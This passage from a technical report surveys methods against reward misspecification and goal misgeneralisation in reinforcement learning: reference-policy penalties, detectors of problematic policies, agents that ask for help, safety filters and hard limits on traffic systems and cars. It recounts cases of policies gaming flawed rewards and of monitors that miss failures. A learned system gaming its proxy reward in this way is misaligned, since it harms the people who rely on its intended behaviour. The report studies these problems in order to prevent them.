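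### Staying close to a trusted policy

Comparing the car on the ramp with human drivers is more useful, since they almost never stop there permanently. Laidlaw and colleagues use this kind of comparison to penalise a new policy for spending its time in situations that a trusted *reference policy* rarely meets. They assume that the proxy and the intended reward have a positive correlation *r* over the situations that the reference policy meets.

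The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how much the new policy differs from the reference policy. It is based on the ratio of how often the new policy is in a given situation to how often the reference policy is. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's own experience, minus one. If human drivers are the reference and spend one moment in a thousand stopped on the ramp, and the new policy spends all its time there, the ratio is 1,000 and χ² is 999.

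Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

gain in intended reward ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)],

where each gain is over the reference policy and is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Suppose *r* is 0.8. If the new policy gains 0.5 on the proxy and χ² is 0.25, it gains at least (0.5 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.25 on the intended reward. If it gains 1 on the proxy but χ² is 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, and the policy may be worse than the reference. Training therefore maximises the proxy minus a multiple of √χ².

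Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, but it differs in two ways. First, it usually measures the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which averages the logarithm of the ratio. For the car that is always stopped, this gives about 6.9 instead of 999, so it deters extreme behaviour much less. Second, it compares the actions two policies choose in the same situation, not the situations they end up in. If an insulin policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference at every step, each difference looks small, but the patient's blood sugar can drift far outside the healthy range.

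Comparing situations is harder, because nobody can directly calculate how often a policy reaches each one. Laidlaw and colleagues train another network to tell the new policy's experience from the reference policy's, and reduce the reward where it can easily tell them apart.

The table compares the results with two of the penalties to the earlier scores for the reference policy and for training on the intended reward. Scores closer to zero are better, and the traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

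| Simulation | Reference policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, training on the flawed rewards had produced policies far worse than the reference policy. With the χ² penalty, training achieved about 85% of the improvement over the reference policy that the intended reward made possible in the traffic and insulin simulations, but only about 11% in the epidemic simulation. A much better policy was possible there, but it was presumably too unlike the reference for the penalty to allow.

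Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the penalty on a chatbot, using a large reward model to stand in for people's real judgement and a smaller one as the proxy. The chatbot scored 16.4 before it was trained on the proxy, 9.2 after training with no penalty, 16.8 with the KL penalty and 16.9 with the χ² penalty. Both penalties prevented the drop, and the difference between them was small compared with the variation between runs. Comparing actions is equivalent to comparing situations for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but not for an agent that takes many steps, where Laidlaw and colleagues expect their version to matter more.

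These results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because they use the best penalty strength for each one. The researchers found that strength by scoring policies on the intended reward, which an engineer who has only a flawed reward can't do. The theory suggests a strength, but calculating it requires knowing the correlation between the flawed reward and the intended one. However, the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths than the KL penalty.

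Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments showed that starting from a trusted policy is not enough, so the penalty has to apply throughout training. It has no effect once training ends. If the traffic then changes, a policy that stayed close to human driving in the simulator may no longer do so.

### Describing the goal in words

In a 2023 master's thesis, Giulio Starace proposed giving the agent a description of its task in ordinary language as well as rewards. The theory was that language carries more information about what someone wants, so fewer wrong goals would fit. For example, "get the coin" seems to rule out "go to the right-hand end".

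This is plausible, but Starace's argument relies on an expectation, not a measurement, of how much information words carry. Ecosyste.ms' *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, a directory entry for the thesis's code, lists two demonstrations, with the instructions "turn on the light bulb" and "go to the key". These can show that an agent responds to instructions. To show that language prevents goal misgeneralisation, a researcher would have to compare agents trained with and without language in a situation where the instruction conflicts with a familiar proxy.

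Later tests of robots come closer to this, with discouraging results. The models that Fang and colleagues tested often continued an old task when given a new instruction. An instruction does not narrow down the goal if the agent can score perfectly in training without using it. In the "get the coin" example, an agent that has only had one instruction does not need to learn what "coin" means.

Large language models contain a good deal of information about what people want before anyone trains them on a task. Dragan once worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it had no information showing that people cared about it. By 2024, she could get that information by asking a language model. Her remaining concern was that developers have no dependable way to turn it into a training objective. A model she tested rejected a plan to give people fake happiness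 when asked to explain its answer, but accepted the same plan when asked only for yes or no, so a reward based on such answers would depend on the wording of the question.

### Keeping several goals open

An agent can also work out several goals that fit its training and choose between them later. Armstrong and colleagues call this *concept extrapolation*, the safe extension of concepts learned in training to new situations. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the game in which agents run past the coin to the end of the level.

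The researchers first trained an agent in the usual way, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving rewards, and saved pictures from the first 50 steps of each. The researchers' algorithm compared these pictures with the rewarded and unrewarded pictures from training, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

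The agent can then pursue the average of the two candidate rewards, which Armstrong and colleagues call the "prudent" option. Alternatively, it can show a person one typical picture for each candidate and ask which is right. After one answer, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 new levels.

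| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both goals | 65.4% |
| Asks a person one question | 71.7% |

The agent that moves right at random gets the coin in 55.5% of the levels by running into it, so the improvement over that baseline is more informative than the raw score. The agent with ordinary training beat the baseline by 3.6 percentage points, and the agent that asked a question beat it by 16.2. In one level, the ordinary agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, while the other agent went back for the coin.

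This is a real improvement, but the paper's full title overstates it by saying that the method solves goal misgeneralisation. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. No agent in the comparison had trained with real rewards for randomly placed coins, so it is unclear how many of those misses came from a wrong goal and how many from lack of skill. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check, and Armstrong and colleagues tested it in only one game.

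The method also needs data from the new situation to tell the candidate goals apart. The agent collected its pictures by exploring the new levels, where mistakes do no harm. A driverless car could not explore an unfamiliar situation so freely, although its developers could use recordings from cars with human drivers.

Pursuing the average of the candidate rewards worked in CoinRun because heading for the right-hand end does little harm when the coin is the real goal. It would be a poor choice for Alice's robot, because the average leads through the lava. An engineer who keeps several candidate goals must still decide how cautious the system should be when those goals conflict.

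### Choosing between the methods

An engineer has to know which kind of failure to expect before choosing a method, because methods that fix a wrong learned goal usually rely on a correct reward, and methods that fix a wrong reward usually rely on a trustworthy designer or reference policy. Combining methods might cover more cases. For example, an engineer could use an adversary to find unusual situations and ask a person about the reward in each one before training on it. The table lists the most realistic test of each method described in this report.

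| Method | Failure it addresses | What it assumes | Most realistic test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain randomisation | Wrong learned goal | Distinguishing situations are common enough in training | CoinRun |
| Regret-based training | Wrong learned goal | The reward is correct in rare situations, and regret can be estimated | Small simulated mazes |
| Inverse reward design | Reward that omits something absent from training | The reward works well where the designer tested it | Simulated maps with unlabelled terrain |
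| Staying close to a trusted policy | Wrong reward | The reference policy is acceptable, and the reward is a good guide to its behaviour | A chatbot with simulated human judgement |
| Describing the goal in words | Wrong learned goal | The agent cannot do well in training without using the words | Robot arms on a tabletop |
| Keeping several goals open | Wrong learned goal | The agent can safely observe the new situation, and the right goal is among the candidates | CoinRun |

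## Checks before release and safeguards in operation

Better training makes a model less likely to learn a wrong goal, but no method tested so far rules this out. Engineers can also assume that something has gone wrong, and try to find it before release or limit the harm afterwards.

### Policies that people can read

Nobody can learn much by reading the millions of numbers in a neural network. A *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action, is easier to follow. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* shows how to train such a tree by ordinary reinforcement learning. A neural network acts as the critic during training, but the tree alone chooses the actions.

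One test used a small grid world in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The decision tree solved this task reliably, but anyone reading its questions could see that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, and could predict that it would fail if the layout changed. It did get stuck when the goal and the lava moved. Neural networks had the same weakness, but to find it an engineer would have had to think of moving the goal. After retraining on random layouts, the tree could solve those too.

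The tree was readable partly because the agent's view was a grid of nine squares, each containing something with a name. A question about one square therefore meant something to a person, which would not be true of a question about the brightness of one pixel in a car's camera.

Trees can also perform worse than neural networks. In a simulated moon landing, the trained tree averaged −57 points and a neural network averaged 241, although the two performed about equally in most of the grid worlds. Engineers can instead train a neural network and then fit a tree that imitates it. On the moon landing, an imitation with about 270 nodes (questions and final actions) scored −150, so an engineer who read that tree would have been studying a much worse policy than the network in use.

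### Comparing a new policy with a trusted one

Engineers can also compare a policy's behaviour with that of a policy they already trust. Pan and colleagues, who ran the merging experiment, turned this into a test called Polynomaly. A detector receives a policy that people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify a new policy as acceptable or problematic without access to the intended reward.

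The detector runs the new policy in the simulator. At regular intervals, it measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in the new policy's current situation. It scores the new policy by the average or the range of these differences. The table shows the chance that a problematic policy scores higher than an acceptable one, so random guessing would give 50%.

| Simulation and flaw in the reward | Problematic policies | Average difference | Range of differences |
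| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, mean speed in place of commute time | 7 of 23 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, no political cost | 6 of 13 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector performed close to chance on at least one task, and an engineer would not know in advance which detector to use. The detector based on the average difference did poorly on the reward that led cars to stop on the ramp.

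To use a detector, an engineer also has to choose a cut-off score above which to reject a policy. Pan and colleagues report the best result from any cut-off, using a measure that combines missed problems and false alarms. For the epidemic, the best detector's result matches catching all six problematic policies and wrongly rejecting one of the seven acceptable ones. For merging with the wrong weights, the best result was no better than rejecting all ten policies. Detection would probably be harder in real use, because Pan and colleagues left out policies they found difficult to classify.

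A more basic problem is that these detectors measure how much a policy differs from a trusted one, not whether it is harmful. A detector might reject a policy that differs because it is much better. It will also pass a policy that matches the trusted one throughout the simulator, whatever that policy does in situations the simulator leaves out. The method is therefore better suited to finding a wrong reward than to finding a wrong goal that produces the right behaviour in training.

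### Agents that ask for help

A deployed system can hand control to someone else when it meets an unfamiliar situation. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level, and an expert agent with coins in random places. When the first agent was unsure, it asked the expert to choose its next move. It counted as unsure, for example, when the probability it gave its preferred move was lower than in 80% of training moments.

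The agent got the coin more often this way than with no help. But it mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin. It rarely asked at the coin, presumably because running right had always worked and so its uncertainty was low. An agent that asked at random moments did significantly better with the same amount of help. Trinh and colleagues also tried a program that detects unusual images, which did only about as well as asking at random.

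To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies to decide when to ask, using levels with randomly placed coins. Engineers usually couldn't do this, because they don't have the deployment situations in advance. The policy that received the game's picture asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other policy, which received only the first agent's internal representation of the picture, asked 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. They suggest that the first agent's internal representation does not include the coin. If so, no warning signal based on that representation could have shown that the coin had moved.

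Asking also takes up the expert's time. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by deducting α × *R̄* from the agent's reward for each step that the expert controls. *R̄* is the expert's average reward per step, and the user chooses α between 0 and 1. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, *R̄* is 0.1. With α at 0.5, an agent that hands over the whole task keeps 5 of the 10 points.

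In a comparison of 23 ways of deciding when to ask, across 19 games and simulated robot tasks, no method came first in more than three tasks, and asking at random was again among the strongest. In ten of the tasks, a policy trained on the deployment situations did substantially better, so there is much room for improvement.

Danesh and colleagues simulated deployment to choose how readily an agent should ask an expert for help. They trained a deliberately weak agent on a few tasks and used the fully trained agent as its expert. This let the engineer choose a setting without access to the real expert or the new situations. However, the weak agent has to be about as bad at the training tasks as the real one will be in deployment, so the engineer needs a rough idea in advance of how badly the real one will do.

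### When asking provably works

Some mistakes can't be undone, so an agent cannot learn to avoid them by trial and error. If one of two untried actions leads to permanent success and the other to permanent failure, the agent cannot tell which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mentor can solve this problem. The agent asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. Over time, its average shortfall compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help.

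The proof assumes that the agent can measure how similar two situations are, and that what is right in one is nearly right in a similar one. The CoinRun agent seems to have lacked this ability, since it apparently did not distinguish between levels with the coin in different places.

Learning may also be very slow. If situations vary in *n* independent ways, the bound on the average shortfall after *T* steps shrinks roughly in proportion to *T* raised to the power −1/(2*n* + 2). Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when *n* is 1, and about four million times as many when *n* is 10. A camera image can vary in thousands of ways, although far fewer of them may matter.

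### Robots that ask, and what happens when many ask at once

Instructions given to robots in speech or writing may be unclear. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) built a robot arm that predicts the result of each of ten possible movements. A language model then compares descriptions of those results with the instruction, and can also answer "none of the above". On its own, the model was overconfident, especially when the instruction was ambiguous.

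The researchers corrected this with *conformal prediction*, which uses past cases to decide how much confidence is enough. They collected 80 practice cases and recorded the probability the model had given to a correct option in each. They ranked these probabilities from highest to lowest and used the 69th as the cut-off, because 85% of 81 is 68.85. In use, the robot keeps every option whose probability meets the cut-off. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user a question, such as which bin to use. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm.

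The table gives the average share of steps that needed human help. A question counts as one step.

| Task | Calibrated robot | Person watches and steps in | Robot asks when several trained policies disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cup into a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block into a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Nut on to a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

The method guarantees that the correct options meet the cut-off at least 85% of the time, but only if the new cases have the same distribution as the practice cases. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold after a distribution shift, when the robot is most likely to need it.

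*INSIGHT* (2025) instead bases requests for help on the probabilities that a vision-language-action model gives to its own movements. Trinh and colleagues used a similar signal in CoinRun, but it came too late. A robot that gives a high probability to reaching for the wrong object might also fail to ask for help.

Requests can also arrive all at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so many cars asked staff for confirmation that replies were late and some cars held up traffic. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", not an apparent fault in the cars' software. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that some taxis were blocking one another, which is hard to resolve if staff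 deal with each car separately. A company that staffs for the average number of requests will have too few people on such a day.

### Overriding unsafe actions

A car about to hit something has no time to ask for help. A *safety filter* is a program between the policy and the machine that lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. It works whatever goal the policy has learned. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, note that the most common kind of reinforcement learning, which uses no model of how the machine moves, offers no safety guarantee of its own. They also set out control problems with limits separate from the objective. Progress can't offset breaking such a limit, but enough of it can outweigh a crash penalty in a reward, as happened with the CARLA reward.

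The filter has to act before the harm becomes unavoidable. A car travelling at speed *v* with brakes that slow it by *b* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. At 20 m/s with 5 m/s² of braking, this is 400/10 = 40 metres. If an obstacle is *d* metres ahead, the car's safety margin is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*).

The safe set contains every combination of distance and speed for which *h* is at least zero. To keep the car inside it, the filter allows only actions that satisfy the *barrier condition*:

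rate of change of *h* ≥ −*k* × *h*.

The constant *k* sets how quickly the car may use up its margin. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but it must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. If the car starts with a positive margin and always obeys the condition, the margin never becomes negative.

For a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, *h* changes at a rate of −20 − 4*u*, where *u* is the car's acceleration. With *k* set to 0.5 per second, the filter imposes these limits:

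| Distance to obstacle | Margin | What the filter allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 m | 60 m | Acceleration up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | Constant speed or slower |
| 60 m | 20 m | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 40 m | 0 m | Full braking at 5 m/s² |

If the policy asks for gentle acceleration at 60 metres, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead, the permitted action closest to the request.

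The guarantee can fail if the numbers used to calculate it are wrong. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 metres to stop. If it starts braking 40 metres from an obstacle, it will hit it at about 14 m/s. A one-second delay before braking, like the one in Uber's software, would add 20 metres to the stopping distance. Engineers can use data to estimate how a machine moves and allow for errors in the estimate. But Schoellig and colleagues warn that for at least one such method, the safety guarantee becomes overconfident if the assumed form of the model is wrong.

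Most machines are harder to analyse than a car on a straight road, and engineers often can't calculate the full safe set. Some filters avoid that calculation by relying on a simple backup manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop. The filter allows an action only if it predicts that the machine could take the action, then switch to the backup and stay safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs of this kind. Such filters can be overcautious, because they may reject an action that a better manoeuvre would have made safe.

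### Limits on traffic signals

Traffic engineers have relied on hard limits for decades. A *minimum green time* prevents a signal from changing back too soon. A person who walks at one metre per second needs 12 seconds to cross a 12-metre road, and the controller has to allow that time however many cars are waiting. Many signal cabinets also contain a *conflict monitor*, a separate device that checks the electrical supply to the lamps. If two conflicting directions have a green light at once, the monitor takes over from the controller and sets the lights flashing. It needs only a list of which greens conflict, and no information about the traffic or the controller's program.

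These safeguards are already in place, but when Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) reviewed the research in *The Real Deal*, they knew of no signal controller trained by reinforcement learning that had ever been deployed. They describe four obstacles. Simulated controllers usually receive accurate counts of cars, while real detectors make mistakes and break down. Controllers at different junctions need to exchange information, but poor wireless connections lose or delay messages. Authorities need evidence that a controller meets their rules, which is hard to obtain from a neural network. Finally, most simulations contain only identical cars. Of 160 papers covered by an earlier survey, three included vehicles other than private ones, and only one included pedestrians.

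Researchers have made some progress on the rules. One team passed its policy's choices through logical rules based on real signal controllers, and another stopped its system from acting while pedestrians were on the crossing. Others have fitted readable decision trees to learned controllers. Some teams instead added a penalty for predicted crashes to the reward. This might make training easier, but the resulting policy can shorten waits by raising the risk of a crash.

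Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of deployment mainly to regulatory and safety risks. Hard limits reduce those risks but do not remove them, because each limit prevents only the failure it was designed for. For example, one of Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton's rewards kept pedestrians waiting. A minimum green time would not have helped them, because it applies only once the light is green. A conflict monitor would not have helped either, because it does not react to a red light that lasts too long. A maximum waiting time would have solved the problem, but only if someone had thought to add it.

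### Hazards without a fault

A conflict monitor catches faulty equipment, but a learned system can cause harm even when every part is working. For cars, ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in the electronics, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault. Such hazards can come from gaps in the specification, limits on what a sensor or algorithm can do, and foreseeable misuse.

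ISO 21448 divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. For known hazards, the engineers change the design or restrict its use. They also search for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and road tests, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard fits Waymo's school-bus defect well, since the software worked as written but ranked two aims in the wrong order. It requires engineers to look for such problems but can't guarantee that they will find them.

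Engineers can guard against distribution shift by restricting a system to defined operating conditions, which the car industry calls its *operational design domain*. A maker might limit a driverless car to certain streets, speeds and weather. If engineers have trained a lift controller only on morning traffic, they can switch to a conventional controller at noon. But they can only list conditions that they expect to matter. Someone writing the operating conditions for the CoinRun agent might have specified the types of enemy and obstacle without thinking to say that the coin had to be at the end of the level.

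The system must also detect when it has left its operating conditions and respond safely. Stopping is not always enough, and pulling over was the wrong thing to do when a pedestrian was under the Cruise car.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues more broadly in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents in complex systems happen because the requirements were wrong or working parts interacted badly, rather than because a part broke. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the sensors on its legs had probably given a false signal when the legs unfolded, and that the software had treated this as a landing and shut down the engines while still about 40 metres up. The legs and software each behaved as designed, but the requirements had not properly accounted for the false signal.

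Engineers using Leveson's method of analysis ask whether each command could be dangerous if the system gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. For emergency braking, they would ask what happens if the car doesn't brake hard. One answer is that an unavoidable collision becomes more severe, which Uber's rule didn't account for. Such an omission is easier to notice after a crash, but the question is specific enough to ask beforehand.

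Her argument applies well to the Uber and Waymo rules. It applies less well when a network fails to recognise a pedestrian, because the requirement was right but the network did not meet it. ISO 21448 covers both kinds of problem.

### Whether limits are easier to get right

The main objection to hard limits is that engineers who did not foresee a situation when they wrote the reward may not foresee it when they write the limit either. The usual reply is that a limit such as "do not collide" is much easier to state than a goal such as "drive well".

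The reply is largely right about collisions. Driving well means balancing speed, comfort, fuel use and courtesy, and the reward functions that Knox and colleagues audited show how easily designers get the balance wrong. A rule against collisions doesn't require designers to weigh these aims against each other, and engineers can test it separately from the policy. The rule would also apply to many wrong goals that nobody had thought of.

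But the short rule doesn't cover what to do when a collision is unavoidable or has already happened. The barrier condition has the same gap. Once the margin is negative, even full braking may not be enough, so engineers have to decide separately that the car should still brake as hard as it can.

A rule against collisions also doesn't prevent many other kinds of harm. A car that illegally passes a school bus may never touch anyone, and the car that stopped on the ramp could stay there indefinitely without breaking the rule. Engineers could add a rule against stopping for too long, but it would need exceptions for traffic jams, breakdowns and people in the road. With enough such rules, the list of limits becomes almost as hard to write as the original objective.

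A correct limit can still fail if it relies on the same information as the policy. A filter can't brake for an obstacle that the car's perception software has missed or placed in the wrong lane. Separate sensors and software make it less likely that the policy and the limit will fail together. Volvo's emergency braking could have been such a backup in Uber's test car, but it was switched off.
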